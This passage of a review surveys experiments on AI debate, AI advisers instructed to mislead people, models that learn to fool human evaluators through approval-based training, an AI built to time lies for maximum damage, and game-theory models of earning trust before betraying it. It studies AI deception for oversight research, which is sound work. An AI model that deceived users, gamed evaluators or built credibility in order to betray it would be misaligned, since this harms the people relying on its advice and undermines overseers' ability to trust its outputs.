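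The experiments also tested different things. Parrish and colleagues asked whether arguments help a judge who already has the relevant excerpts, and found that they don't. Michael and colleagues asked whether two advisers are better than one who lies half the time. Khan and colleagues asked the same, and whether two advisers are better than none. The findings of both later studies could be right even if the arguments are useless, as long as the debaters find the right quotations. Neither study gave human judges the quotations without the arguments. When Khan and colleagues tried this with a machine judge, the judge was more accurate than with both, as people had been in 2022.

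Debaters may therefore help mainly by finding evidence that a single dishonest adviser would hide. Elasky and colleagues also suspect that part of the benefit in the hidden-story experiments comes from retrieving evidence. This is still an advantage over consultancy, but it requires a text that both sides can quote and the judge can trust. Advisers' reasons may help less without such a text. In the maths experiments, which had none, they helped judges only on problems that many people could already solve.

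It is also unclear how much the advisers need to respond to each other. Arnesen, Rein and Michael tested double consultancy, in which two consultants argue for opposite answers without seeing what the other writes. On harder questions, a machine judge was right 57% of the time with one consultant, 62% with two separate ones and 66% with a debate. On easier questions, double consultancy and debate did almost equally well. Most of the gain over a single consultant came from hearing both sides. A human version of this comparison would be easy to run with the hidden stories and would show whether people gain anything from the exchange itself.

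The later experiments also had more skilled advisers, and their judges had much more practice than the online workers, who earned 15 cents a question plus 40 cents for a right answer. These experiments used only questions that most people got wrong after 45 seconds with the story but that everyone with unlimited time got right. No experiment has varied these differences one at a time, so their effects can't be separated.

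### Judges who already have an opinion

Judges in the hidden-story experiments had almost no reason to prefer either answer at the start. Michael and colleagues' judges started within five percentage points of 50% confidence in 91% of debates. People are rarely this neutral at the start of a real dispute, and a dishonest adviser can appeal to what they already believe.

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) had people judge claims about COVID-19 that experts had checked against scientific articles. They screened 650 people to find 34 whose views matched the scientific consensus and 34 sceptics. The adviser was GPT-4o, which could cite sources, and judges could ask questions over three rounds. The share of right answers rose from 63% to 70% after debates and fell from 61% to 60% after consultancies.

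The average for consultancies combines large changes in opposite directions. According to the study's breakdown, judges' accuracy rose from 62% to 84% when the consultant argued for the right answer and fell from 61% to 37% when it argued for the wrong one. Debate was less helpful than an honest consultant and much less harmful than a dishonest one, so the choice between debate and consultancy depends on how likely the consultant is to be honest.

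Consultancy did the most harm to people who held the mainstream scientific view of the pandemic. When their first answer was right and the consultant argued against it, only 40% kept it, compared with 61% of sceptics. Consultancy lowered the mainstream group's overall accuracy from 63% to 56%, while debate raised it from 64% to 71%. Sceptics improved in both formats, and the difference between the formats could be due to chance.

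Carro and colleagues' experiment on little-known technologies, with 507 people, is the largest recent one with human judges. The same model argued in both the debate and consultant formats, with no hidden text and no system for verifying quotations. In the main debate group, judges' accuracy rose from 41% before the debate to 58% after it. With a consultant, accuracy went from 51% to 49%, although judges became more confident.

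This result supports debate, but less firmly than the 16-point gain suggests. The debate group happened to start well below chance and so had more room to improve. With only 80 to 90 people in each group, its final nine-point lead over the consultancy group could easily be random variation. Another group read debates and then answered a different question about the same technology. Their accuracy of 58% was not significantly better than guessing. The researchers also wrote the true and false statements themselves and did not have experts in each field verify them.

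An accuracy of 58% is far below the 88% in Khan and colleagues' experiment. The lack of checkable quotations may be one reason, but these judges also had no practice, read only one debate each and often started with a false belief. Combining judgements helped them too. When Carro and colleagues grouped the judges and weighted their votes by confidence, the groups' accuracy rose from 46% before the debate to 65% after it. Discussion was less useful, as people who talked in small groups after reading a debate were right 63% of the time before the discussion and 62% after it.

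### When the adviser is usually right

Debate has a larger advantage over a consultant who lies half the time than it would over a more honest one. In Michael and colleagues' experiment, judges were right 60% of the time with a dishonest human consultant and about 88% of the time with an honest one. If those rates stayed the same, a consultant who was honest 86% of the time would give an overall accuracy of 84%, the same as debate. Judges who knew that the consultant was usually honest would probably trust it more, so consultancy could match debate at a lower rate of honesty.

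Recchia and colleagues studied such advisers partly because they doubted an encouraging result from 2022. Samuel Bowman and colleagues had found that people who talked to an unreliable language model answered hard questions better than either people or the model alone, and suggested that cross-examining the model had helped. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that, on questions of factual knowledge, people who sent the model more than one message were less likely to be right.

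People may have succeeded with a simpler strategy, answering for themselves when they knew the answer and otherwise copying the model. If the model is right on 75% of questions and a person knows the answer to one in five, whether or not the model does, together they will be right on 80%. If the model improves to 95%, the same person raises the total by only one point, to 96%. This strategy doesn't require anyone to detect the model's mistakes, and it helps less as models learn more. The reanalysis doesn't prove that people used it, because they may have sent more messages about the questions they found hardest.

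Recchia and colleagues chose questions that few participants could answer alone, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the artificial language Lojban. In their first study, 192 people each gave initial answers to four questions and then discussed them with GPT-3.5. The model's answer was right on three of the four. Half of the participants first read an argument for each answer, which made the task similar to a one-round debate followed by a conversation with one of the debaters.

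Talking to the model raised participants' accuracy from 55% to 71%, still below the 75% they would have achieved by copying its answer every time. Those who read both arguments finished at 73% and the others at 69%, a difference that could be due to chance. When the model was wrong, the arguments helped by making people less willing to adopt its answer. Based on the average change in each group, someone who began 50% sure of the model's wrong answer would have ended about 74% sure of it after reading both arguments, and 83% sure without them.

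That caution was useful on the one question in four that the model got wrong. On the rest, doubting the model was a mistake. Participants who read both arguments were also worse calibrated overall, which makes sense if the arguments made them doubt an adviser that was usually right. The same doubt would have been more useful with a less reliable adviser.

Some participants caught the model's errors by questioning it. Recchia and colleagues examined 72 conversations in which a person reached the right answer after the model had first given a wrong one. In 20 of them, the model switched to supporting the right answer. In 40, participants found contradictions or worked out the answer from the model's responses. A dishonest expert that stayed consistent would be harder to catch this way.

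Participants in that study spent only about seven minutes on each question and could not look anything up. For the second study, Recchia and colleagues recruited 106 freelancers and gave them 48 questions over several weeks, with about 20 minutes of online research for each question. Everyone saw an answer and an explanation from GPT-4, and the answers were again right 75% of the time. Half the participants also received a list of points to check, which GPT-4 had written to help people evaluate its answer.

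The list did not help. People with it were right 73% of the time and people without it 74%. Both groups again did about as well as someone who always copied GPT-4. For the questions GPT-4 got wrong, experts had confirmed that at least one point on the list was likely to lead a non-expert in the right direction, but often fewer than half were. Online research made both groups more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones.

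## How often do language models talk people into wrong answers?

The models in Recchia and colleagues' studies were usually right and made ordinary mistakes. Liu and colleagues tested how often a model can mislead people when instructed to. They had a model argue for the wrong answer on about half the questions in a quiz, and paid people to do the same.

The experiment ran in February 2025 with 1,242 Americans. Of the judges, 354 chatted with a human adviser, 354 chatted with Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 180 worked alone. Each judge answered ten questions, each with two options. Some were trivia, such as whether Darwin's ship was called the Beagle. Others paired a real answer with an invented one, for example by asking whether the Incan or the "Shiamesh" civilization had no written language. The rest were forecasts, such as whether New York would be warmer in two weeks.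 Judge and adviser had two to three minutes per question. The 50 most persuasive human advisers each won £10, twice the fee for taking part, and the most accurate judges won the same amount.

| Adviser | True advice followed | False advice followed | Right answers after true advice | Right answers after false advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid human | 85.1% | 35.4% | 78.0% | 62.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.6% | 45.7% | 82.4% | 55.1% |

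People working alone were right 70.2% of the time.

The 45.7% is an overestimate of Claude's success, because it includes wrong answers that judges would have given anyway. People working alone were wrong on about 30% of the questions, so a dishonest adviser who said nothing would still have been counted as followed roughly 30% of the time. Compared with people working alone, judges were 15 points less accurate when Claude lied to them and 8 points less accurate when human advisers did. Claude's lies therefore turned about one in five would-be correct answers into wrong ones, and human lies about one in nine. Honest advice from Claude eliminated about two in five of the errors people made alone.

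The forecasting questions make these figures harder to interpret because nobody knew the answers yet. An "honest" adviser argued that a recent trend would continue, and a "dishonest" one argued that it would not. The trend held for 14 of the 18 forecasting questions, so the "dishonest" advice was right on the other four. On questions with known answers, judges were wrong 40% of the time when Claude lied and 28% of the time when a human did, compared with about 20% when they answered alone.

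People were less likely to follow lies on easy questions, but some still did. On 12 of the 54 questions, more than 90% of people working alone answered correctly. Excluding those 12 raises the rate at which people followed Claude's lies from 45.7% to 50.2%, which implies that they still followed roughly 30% of its lies on the easy questions. The equivalent figure for human liars is about 17%.

About half the advice was true, so the gains and losses nearly cancelled out. Judges advised by Claude were right on about 69% of all their questions, almost the same as people working alone, but their average confidence was higher (79% versus 67%).

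### Why was Claude more persuasive?

Liu and colleagues published some of the conversations. One human adviser claimed that Darwin sailed on the Terrier, named after the shipbuilder's favourite breed of dog. Claude told another judge that the ship was the Endeavour and that people confused it with the Beagle because Darwin had written about beagles. Claude also claimed to have learned this in a history of science class. The Endeavour was Captain Cook's ship, so a judge who half remembered the name might well have found the lie plausible.

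Claude wrote about 70 words per question and the human advisers 14. Claude also sounded more certain. It used words like "absolutely" and "totally" more often, while human advisers used cautious words such as "maybe" about 40% more often than Claude did. Judges complied more with advisers who used emphatic words, and in a statistical model, emphatic wording accounted for about 1.5 points of Claude's overall lead of nearly 8. Length had no clear effect after controlling for the other features.

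This analysis can't show that emphatic words caused the difference, and its list of them left out "definitely", which Claude used repeatedly in the published conversations. A second model, DeepSeek v3, used the listed words more often than Claude but was less persuasive overall, so a confident style is probably only a small part of the explanation.

Judges could still be talked into wrong answers when they knew the adviser was an AI. Afterwards, 91% of the judges who had talked to Claude correctly said it was an AI. About half of those with a human adviser also thought they had talked to an AI, and these judges followed the advice about as often as those who thought the adviser was human.

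Claude's lead began at about 13 points and fell by about one point per question during the quiz. This was mainly because judges followed its lies less often, with the rate dropping by 1.6 points per question. They followed its true advice about as often at the end as at the start, and human liars stayed equally persuasive throughout. Nobody told judges the right answers during the quiz, so they must have become suspicious on their own. Claude's messages repeated the same rhetorical patterns more than human ones did, but merely tiring of its style should have made judges less willing to follow its true advice too.

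Liu and colleagues tested DeepSeek v3 in a second study with 559 people, replacing the forecasts with questions about finance and conspiracy theories. Judges were right 75% of the time on their own, 84% when DeepSeek argued for the right answer and 58% when it argued for the wrong one. This study had no human advisers, so the researchers compared DeepSeek with those from the first study on the types of question that both studies included. Judges followed 35% of DeepSeek's lies and 28% of the human advisers' lies, but the rates for true advice did not differ significantly.

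The tested version of Claude dates from October 2024 and DeepSeek v3 from December 2024, so both are well behind the best models of late 2026.

### Newer models and harder puzzles

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested two somewhat newer OpenAI models, GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, both from 2025. They used 30 two-option puzzles that people often get wrong, mostly about physics and probability. In one, a sourdough starter doubles in size every day for ten days. It reaches half its final size on day 9, but day 5 is a tempting answer. Students working alone were right 49% of the time.

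Participants first answered every puzzle and rated their confidence from 0 (a pure guess) to 100. They then discussed five of the puzzles with an adviser, spending up to five minutes on each, and answered again, so the researchers could count changes of mind.

In the first experiment, 123 students ended with a puzzle they had felt very unsure about. GPT-4.5 always argued against their answer, whether it was right or wrong. Students switched to the model's answer 82% of the time when it was false and 76% when it was true, a difference that could be due to chance. Jones and colleagues estimated that people this unsure would have switched 40% of the time without any persuasion. After the conversation, average confidence in the answer rose from 21% to 76%, while accuracy fell from 51% to 47%.

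People who start out guessing are easy to sway, so the third experiment made the model's task harder. It targeted one correct answer from each of 420 students, who were 95% confident in those answers on average. GPT-4.5 still talked 42% of them out of the right answer. When the model's message gave only the wrong answer, with no reasons or conversation, 17% switched.

Conversation also helped people accept true answers. On earlier puzzles in the same experiment, among students who did not learn the right answers as they went along, GPT-4.5 changed people's minds 81% of the time when it argued for the truth and 48% when it argued for a falsehood. Bare answers changed minds 25% of the time when they were true and 32% when they were false. Limiting advisers to bare answers would stop many lies from persuading people, but would also lose most of the benefit of honest advice. The true and false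 arguments went to different groups of students, so growing trust in the honest version may explain part of the gap between 81% and 48%.

The fourth experiment compared GPT-5 with human advisers. Its 263 judges were about 90% confident in their first answers to the final puzzle. When arguing for a wrong answer, GPT-5 persuaded 63% of judges and human advisers persuaded 33%. When arguing for the right answer, GPT-5 persuaded 78% and human advisers 65%. Human advisers had to defend whichever answer the researchers assigned, so many were probably explaining physics they didn't understand. They persuaded 26% of judges when defending a wrong answer they had rejected themselves, and 43% when defending a wrong answer they had originally chosen.

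These rates are much higher than in the quiz, where judges lost one right answer in five to Claude's lies. The type of question may explain much of the difference. Someone who remembers that Darwin sailed on the Beagle can rely on that fact, but someone who has reasoned through a puzzle has to consider that they might have made a mistake, and a fluent adviser can always suggest one.

The models made at least one false statement in 94% of the conversations in which they defended a wrong answer, and hardly ever relied only on statements that were true but misleading. They were more successful when their first message included flattery, even after the researchers controlled for how the participant had opened the conversation. But GPT-5 flattered people far less than GPT-4.5 did and was still very persuasive, so flattery can't be essential.

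Some wrong answers were hard to defend. GPT-4.5 conceded that the other answer was right in 54% of the conversations where it had to argue for day 5 in the sourdough puzzle. It conceded far less often on most other puzzles. GPT-5 never conceded in 702 conversations, partly because Jones and colleagues had by then removed the puzzles that caused the most trouble.

### False explanations

Many people read an AI system's verdict and a sentence or two of explanation but never argue with it. *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) studied this situation with 589 Americans. Each participant rated 20 news headlines from 1 ("definitely false") to 5 ("definitely true"), saw an AI verdict on each, and could then change the rating. About half the verdicts were wrong. Some participants saw only "This is true" or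 "This is false", while others also saw a reason written by GPT-3, a much older model. The researchers generated several explanations for each headline and selected the better ones, so participants saw more convincing explanations than GPT-3 would typically write.

A wrong verdict without a reason raised belief in false headlines by an estimated 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding a false explanation increased these effects by 0.32 and 0.72 points. The verdict alone accounted for most of the effect, whereas in the puzzle experiment conversation persuaded more than twice as many people as a bare answer. News headlines may be a special case because readers usually can't work out whether an event took place.

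Danry and colleagues also found that deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, by 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones. They suggest that lies may benefit from novelty and emotional content, as fake news does. A simpler explanation is that ratings had more room to move toward the wrong answer. Someone who already rates a true headline 4 out of 5 can go up only one point after an honest explanation, but down three after a deceptive one. The result therefore does not show that a false argument is more convincing than an equally good true one.

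An earlier version of the study, *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), also describes about 600 people who rated trivia. One of its sample questions has the answer backwards. The paper labels "The black box in a plane is black" as true and the explanation that the box is bright orange as deceptive, although flight recorders are in fact orange. The effects reported above come from the headlines, but the mistake is a reason to be careful with the trivia data.

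### Models that learn to look right

In all these experiments, researchers deliberately produced the misleading advice. But training on human approval can also make a model misleading, because it rewards answers that look right to the raters even when they are wrong.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this by comparing small models before and after such training. One model answered questions about long texts from QuALITY, the collection used in the debate experiments, and defended its choices. Another wrote short programs. The researchers hired 35 freelancers to evaluate the answers, giving them the text and three minutes per answer. Ten students who knew the programming language had ten minutes per program to decide whether it worked, and could run tests on it.

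Training made evaluators approve the models' work 6 to 14 percentage points more often but hardly made the work more accurate. The next table shows how often evaluators accepted the model's work on tasks it got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and source of the training signal | Wrong work accepted before training | Wrong work accepted after training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, ratings of similar arguments | 41% | 65% |
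| Questions, public preferences between chatbots | 47% | 70% |
| Programs, simple tests | 30% | 48% |

Evaluators misjudged 58.5% of the model's answers after the first kind of training, which is worse than random guessing. When Wen and colleagues instead trained a model on whether its answers were correct, its wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed training signal caused the problem, rather than training itself.

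The trained models made subtler mistakes. Before training, the question-answering model sometimes invented irrelevant evidence, or began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. Afterwards, its invented evidence was more plausible and its arguments were consistent. The programming model's code became harder to read, and its faulty programs could pass all the tests that the evaluators thought of. But this model had never trained on human ratings, because there weren't enough of them. Its training instead rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests for each problem, as a stand-in for a hurried human check, so it is not surprising that it learned to fool people who relied on simple tests.

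Wen and colleagues also tested a detector that uses a model's internal activity. It was very good at recognising faulty programs from a model that other researchers had deliberately built to write them, but did little better than guessing on the approval-trained model. A model that misleads people as a side effect of training may therefore differ internally from one built to mislead them, and experiments with models told to lie may be a poor guide to the first kind.

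The trained models were small even for 2024, with seven billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). The experiment shows that training on human approval can make a model more misleading, but it doesn't show how often this happens with the much larger models of late 2026. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) found a related problem. People rated the accuracy of a false statement before and after reading a model's response to it. Most forms of correction did not reliably make clear to readers that the statement was false. The study focused on corrections that were indirect or mixed with agreement. Models may have learned this tact from training on human approval, but there could be other reasons for it.

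### What protected people?

Everyone in the quiz and puzzle experiments received a mild warning. Jones and colleagues, for example, told participants that the adviser might be wrong and that they should think critically. Many people were still misled, and because neither study had an unwarned group, we can't tell how much the warnings helped.

None of these experiments varied the time limit either, though extra time is of little use to someone who already feels convinced. Wen and colleagues' student programmers spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds on average, compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests, but made more mistakes. In Jones and colleagues' first experiment, participants could talk for five minutes but stopped after an average of 1.2 minutes.

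Confident people were harder to persuade, especially when their initial answer was right. In Jones and colleagues' combined data, the models persuaded an estimated 82% of people who were 50% confident in a right answer, but only 60% of those who were 90% confident. Among people who started with a wrong answer, the same rise in confidence lowered the share persuaded only from 83% to 77%. Confident people who were right presumably had better reasons for their answers, which made the false argument easier to resist.

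People's own opinion of their knowledge was a worse guide to who would be misled. In Danry and colleagues' experiment, participants who considered themselves well informed about a false headline were slightly more likely to believe it after a deceptive explanation. A high score on a test of resisting tempting first answers did not clearly protect people either. *Can LLMs Persuade Humans with Deception?* (Yeo, Jin and colleagues, 2026) did find more vulnerability among people with low scores on such a test and little knowledge of the topic, but its 602 participants read deceptive arguments about social issues, which have no answer key, so it measured changes of opinion rather than mistakes.

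Learning the right answers gave students the clearest protection. In the third puzzle experiment, Jones and colleagues randomly chose which students would see the correct answer after each conversation. When GPT-4.5 had argued for the wrong answer on all four earlier puzzles, it talked 21% of students with feedback out of the right answer on the final puzzle, compared with 48% of those without. But when it had argued for the right answer on all four, feedback made its one lie more effective. GPT-4.5 then misled 67% of students with feedback and 38% of those without.

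## How does trust change over a series of good and bad advice?

In the third puzzle experiment, GPT-4.5 misled students most often when feedback had shown them that its four earlier answers were right. An adviser who wants to mislead a judge on one important question therefore has a reason to answer earlier questions honestly.

*A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models a judge who does not know the adviser's motives and can learn about them only from what the adviser does. An adviser becomes credible by repeatedly giving accurate and valuable information, and in some situations does best to then use that credibility to deceive the judge.

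### When betrayal pays

Suppose a judge faces five questions, each with two possible answers. The first four are worth $1 each and the fifth is worth $10. The judge wins the question's value for a right answer and loses it for a wrong one, and a dishonest adviser gains whatever the judge loses. The judge learns the right answer after each question. The judge follows the adviser until the first lie and guesses from then on.

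A dishonest adviser who lies immediately gains $1 and, on average, nothing more, because the judge's guesses are right half the time. One who tells the truth four times loses $4 and then gains $10 by lying, for a total of $6. Waiting earns the adviser more whenever the last question is worth more than $5.

Answering honestly at first and lying at the end would not pay if the early questions were worth more. At $3 each, four honest answers would cost the adviser $12, more than the final lie could earn. Accurate advice on low-stakes questions is weak evidence of good intentions because a liar loses little by giving it.

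It is hard for a judge to decide how much an adviser's good record proves. Suppose half of all advisers are honest. A judge who thinks the dishonest ones lie at random half the time will be 94% sure that an adviser is honest after four true answers. But if every dishonest adviser waits until the $10 question to lie, the four true answers are no evidence of honesty, and the probability is still 50%. Judges who understood this would gain nothing by following the fifth answer. If they ignored that answer, the dishonest advisers would have given away $4 for nothing. Dishonest advisers facing shrewd judges should therefore vary when they betray them, which makes a good record some evidence of honesty, but weaker evidence than it seems.

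Waiting also has risks when the adviser can't be sure how long the game will last, as the chess adviser discovered after planning a late betrayal.

The same reasoning can keep a selfish adviser honest. A consultant who earns $1,000 a month from a client has little reason to cheat the client out of $5,000 while years of payments remain. Sobel sees this as a justification for long-term arrangements without binding contracts. The risk of cheating increases when the arrangement is about to end, or when a single betrayal is worth more than all the remaining payments.

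### Advisers with changing incentives

Diaconescu, Mathys and colleagues (2014), in *Inferring on the Intentions of Others by Hierarchical Bayesian Learning*, tested whether people can track an adviser whose interests change. They adapted a task from Behrens and colleagues (2008), in which participants believed that computer-generated advice came from a person. In the version of the Behrens task that *Psychopathy-related traits and the use of reward and social information* describes, people chose between a blue and a green rectangle 290 times and had to keep learning because the odds changed during the experiment.

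Diaconescu and colleagues instead used real advisers. They split 32 young men into 16 pairs, each with a judge and an adviser. The judge predicted blue or green on 192 trials. A pie chart showed him the true odds, which ranged from 55:45 to 75:25 in favour of one colour. The adviser received a hint that was right 80% of the time, then held up a blue or green card. The two men sat facing each other but could not communicate in any other way.

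The judge gained a point for each right prediction and lost one for each wrong one. He earned a bonus of 10 Swiss francs for finishing above 65 points, or 20 francs for finishing above 115. The adviser earned 20 francs if the judge finished with 35 to 50 points, and 10 francs if he finished with 95 to 110. The adviser therefore had a reason to help until the judge reached the lower range, and then to hold him back. If the judge got past that range, the adviser's best option was to help him again. The judge knew that the adviser had his own incentives and that his intentions might change, but he didn't know what the incentives were.

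Nine of the 16 advisers followed this pattern of helping, misleading and helping again. Their advice was right 74% of the time, which implies they passed on their hints honestly on about nine trials in ten. Judges therefore had only a modest amount of deception to detect. Four other advisers tried to help throughout because they thought it fair for both men to get a bonus. The remaining three tried to confuse the judge from the start, and their advice was right only 56% of the time.

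Those three were the only advisers to earn the 20 francs. A judge who ignored all advice and always picked the more likely colour would finish with about 58 points on average, not far above the range these advisers were aiming for. They could therefore do well just by giving useless advice, without first winning the judge's trust.

### A model of learning whom to trust

A simple way to describe the judge's learning is the Rescorla-Wagner model, which researchers also use to describe how people learn which choices bring rewards. The judge has an estimate of how often the adviser is right and updates it after each trial:

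new estimate = old estimate + learning rate × (result − old estimate)

The result is 1 if the advice was true and 0 if it was false. The part in brackets is the prediction error, the difference between the result and what the judge expected. Suppose the judge expects the advice to be right 80% of the time and has a learning rate of 0.2. False advice lowers the estimate to 64%, while true advice raises it only to 84%, because the judge already expected the advice to be true. After one piece of false advice, the judge needs three pieces of true advice for the estimate to rise back above 80%.

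A fixed learning rate is a poor compromise when advisers can change. With a rate of 0.5, one false recommendation would reduce the estimate from 80% to 40%. That is sensible if the adviser has just turned hostile, but an overreaction if he passed on a bad hint in good faith. With a rate of 0.05, the estimate would fall only to 76%, and the judge would be slow to notice a betrayal. *Neural Dynamics of Social Cognition*, which uses a version of the same game, distinguishes between an adviser who moves from mostly honest to mostly misleading advice and one who follows a single strategy that produces a steady share of errors.

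Diaconescu and colleagues compared 12 models, and in the one that best explained the judges' choices, the judge also estimates how quickly the adviser's intentions are changing. When recent results suggest a change, the learning rate rises, so each new result counts for more. The rate is also higher when the judge is already unsure about the adviser. The model also captured how judges acted on their beliefs less consistently when the adviser seemed changeable.

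To check the model, the researchers asked each judge eight times during the game whether the adviser was helpful, misleading or uninformative. The model's estimates matched the answers well, but those from the simpler Rescorla-Wagner model did not significantly predict them. The study had only 16 judges, too few to show how common each style of learning is.

One judge noticed halfway through that his adviser had changed, but he revised his opinion much more slowly than another judge did. The adviser had behaved as the judge expected during the first half, and the judge did not expect much change. If the model is right, a deceptive adviser could exploit this by behaving consistently for a long time before lying, because a judge who considers an adviser stable will at first treat a lie as an ordinary mistake.

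### Did learning improve decisions?

The judges in Diaconescu and colleagues' study were right 73% of the time. This was better than the 65% expected from always choosing the more likely colour on the pie chart, but no better than the 74% from always following the advice. Learning helped the judges when the adviser was worthless, because they mostly stopped listening to him. With more helpful advisers, caution could lose them points. On average, judges gave the pie chart more weight than the advice, although most advisers were more accurate than the chart.

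Each pair also played a version in which the adviser wore a blindfold and drew his cards from six decks. Each deck's advice was right either 80% or 20% of the time, and the judge could see which deck each card came from. A judge who knew this could have been right on 80% of the trials by following the good decks and doing the opposite of the bad ones' advice. The judges were right on only 64%, about what they would have scored using the pie chart alone.

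Diaconescu and colleagues take this as evidence that people rely more on advice, and perform better, when the adviser gives it intentionally. But the judges also had to remember six decks' records instead of one person's, which may have made the task harder. A follow-up, *Neural arbitration between social and individual learning systems*, found that people were less accurate, took the advice less often and wagered fewer points when conditions were changeable.

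### Trust in AI advisers at the start

Sobel's dishonest adviser has to earn trust before abusing it, but people may trust a language model from the first conversation. Jones and colleagues found that people relied heavily on the models early on, and that this reliance fell when they saw evidence of errors, rather than growing as good advice accumulated.

In the first puzzle experiment, students learned the right answer after each conversation. On the final puzzle, GPT-4.5 moved their confidence about 14 points further if it had been right on all four earlier puzzles than if it had been right on two. The difference between being right on two and being right on none could be due to chance. In the second experiment, students received no feedback, and a model that had always been wrong was about as persuasive as one that had always been right.

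A good record also increased the influence of bare answers about as much as it did for conversations. This suggests that students were learning how often a source was right, rather than becoming attached to a pleasant partner. Something besides the record probably mattered too, because language models benefited more from a helpful record than human advisers did.

People can sometimes learn how much to trust an adviser without feedback if they know enough to judge the advice themselves. Jones and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people adjusted to an adviser whose guesses were much less accurate than their own. This may also be why quiz takers, who knew some of the answers, followed fewer of Claude's lies as the quiz went on.

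### An AI team member that learned when to lie

Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Lie*, built an AI adviser that predicted how much trust it would lose by lying and planned its lies accordingly. They had 75 university students play 25 rounds of trivia in teams of three. In each round, the players answered a question separately, saw the AI's answer and discussed what to do. Each player then divided influence points among the three humans and the AI. The team's score was the number of points it gave to whoever was right, and everyone saw the correct answer at the end of the round.

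The AI gave honest advice for the first ten rounds and was right 75% of the time. For the last 15 rounds, it chose between a true and a false answer using a model of how the players would divide their points. It simulated future rounds to find the choices that would do the most damage overall. A lie might lower the score now but reduce the AI's influence later, so the AI sometimes did more damage overall by telling the truth.

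When the AI lied, it gave the same answer as the most accurate player so far, provided this player was wrong in that round, so the team saw its best player and the AI agree on a wrong answer. To simplify the planning, the researchers assumed the AI would answer correctly whenever all three players were right and incorrectly whenever all three were wrong.

Musaffar and colleagues tried two models of the players. One calculated trust from the AI's earlier successes and failures. The other, a neural network (a program that learns patterns from data), predicted the players' behaviour from the last five rounds. Teams scored lower with both models than in their honest rounds, but the drop was statistically significant only for the 13 teams that faced the neural network, not for the 12 that faced the simpler model. The neural network also did significantly more harm than the simpler model.

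No team played all 25 rounds with an honest AI, so tiredness or harder questions may have contributed to the drop. Those factors are less likely to explain the difference between the two versions, which suggests that the timing of the lies mattered. But the experiment had no AI that lied equally often at random, so it can't show how much of the damage came from planning rather than from bad advice alone.

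Players gave fewer points to the AI's answers as its errors accumulated. Musaffar and colleagues concluded that this distrust came too late, after the AI had done significant harm. They suspect that players began with a high opinion of the AI because of their experience with systems such as ChatGPT, or that seeing it miss an easy question greatly reduced their trust in it. Even as they lost trust in the AI, players did not learn to give more weight to their best teammate or less to their worst one.

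Musaffar and colleagues had several language models divide the points in place of the human teams, using the teams' records and chat logs. DeepSeek-R1 did slightly better than the human teams over the whole game, but the attacks significantly lowered every model's score. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so newer ones might do better.

### Does trust recover?

In the learning model, trust recovers if the adviser gives enough true advice, although a judge who has stopped listening may take longer to act on it. *When AI Persuades* (2026) found some evidence of recovery among people who saw a mix of correct and deliberately misleading explanations from an AI. They trusted the next explanation less after detecting a longer run of misleading ones (a correlation of −0.28) and more after a longer run of correct ones (0.32). Both correlations are moderate, and the first may partly reflect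 differences between people, because a suspicious person is likely both to detect more deception and to trust less. Trust declined slightly over the whole series of tasks.

An adviser can also try to regain trust by apologising, explaining or making promises. In research on robots, these attempts become less effective as failures accumulate, according to a review in *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026). Breaking a promise also reduces trust in the robot more than failing again after a simpler apology or explanation.

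### When errors show only later

In most of these experiments, the judge could connect each result to a particular piece of advice. *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (Parakh and Feigh, 2026) studied a naval game in which that was much harder. Each of the 26 players commanded five aircraft in six games lasting up to seven minutes. Once a minute, one AI adviser recommended how many aircraft should defend the player's carrier, and another recommended how many should attack the enemy's. Players could follow the battle on screen, but the final score depended on the whole sequence of decisions.

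Both AIs gave honest but imperfect advice. The defence adviser tended to send several aircraft as soon as the enemy arrived, whereas players scored higher when they sent defenders later and a few at a time. The timing of attacks mattered less, but after a bad game, players who had attacked early often delayed their next attack and kept the same defensive strategy. After the heaviest losses, they also tended to choose more cautious strategies overall, although a somewhat riskier defence would have been better for most of them.

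Parakh and Feigh interpret this as players blaming the wrong adviser. But they inferred blame from what players did next, and a player might delay an attack to keep aircraft in reserve without blaming the attack adviser. They themselves suggest that players associated losing with having too little defence. The games also varied in difficulty, and the advisers were less well trained in the easy ones, so a strategy that failed in one game might have been reasonable in the next.

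Even if players blamed neither adviser, their corrections left the more damaging advice largely in place. In the learning model, a judge knows which recommendation was false, but these players saw only that they had lost. Delayed feedback would also hinder an attacker like the one in the trivia game, which needed prompt and accurate information about who had been right. For that reason, Musaffar and colleagues consider their method best suited to tasks with immediate feedback. An adviser that did not need this information could keep its influence longer when feedback is delayed, because the judge would have no clear error to react to.

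## How good are people at naming the liar?

When results come late or never, a judge has to use what an adviser says and how they say it to decide whether they are honest. Psychologists have tested this skill for decades, usually by playing people short statements by strangers and asking which ones are lies. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) pooled 206 reports of such experiments, with 24,483 judges. On average, the judges were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. No group averaged more than 73%, and most differences between groups were small.

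Judges recognised 61% of true statements but only 47% of lies, because they tended to believe what they heard. Bond and DePaulo suggest that people accept most statements at face value and hesitate to call one a lie, since that means calling the speaker a liar. They also argue that people imagine liars as tormented and ashamed, so an honest person who is anxious to be believed can look guilty. In studies where speakers had a special reason to want to be believed, judges called slightly fewer of their statements true.

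Seeing the speaker seems to help judges little. Judges were similarly accurate with transcripts, sound recordings and video with sound, but less accurate with silent video than with transcripts. Judges are therefore probably at little disadvantage in most of the experiments on AI advice, where the advisers communicate only in text. In 11 studies that compared the two, people who spoke with the possible liar were also not significantly more accurate than people who only observed.

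### When lies are rare

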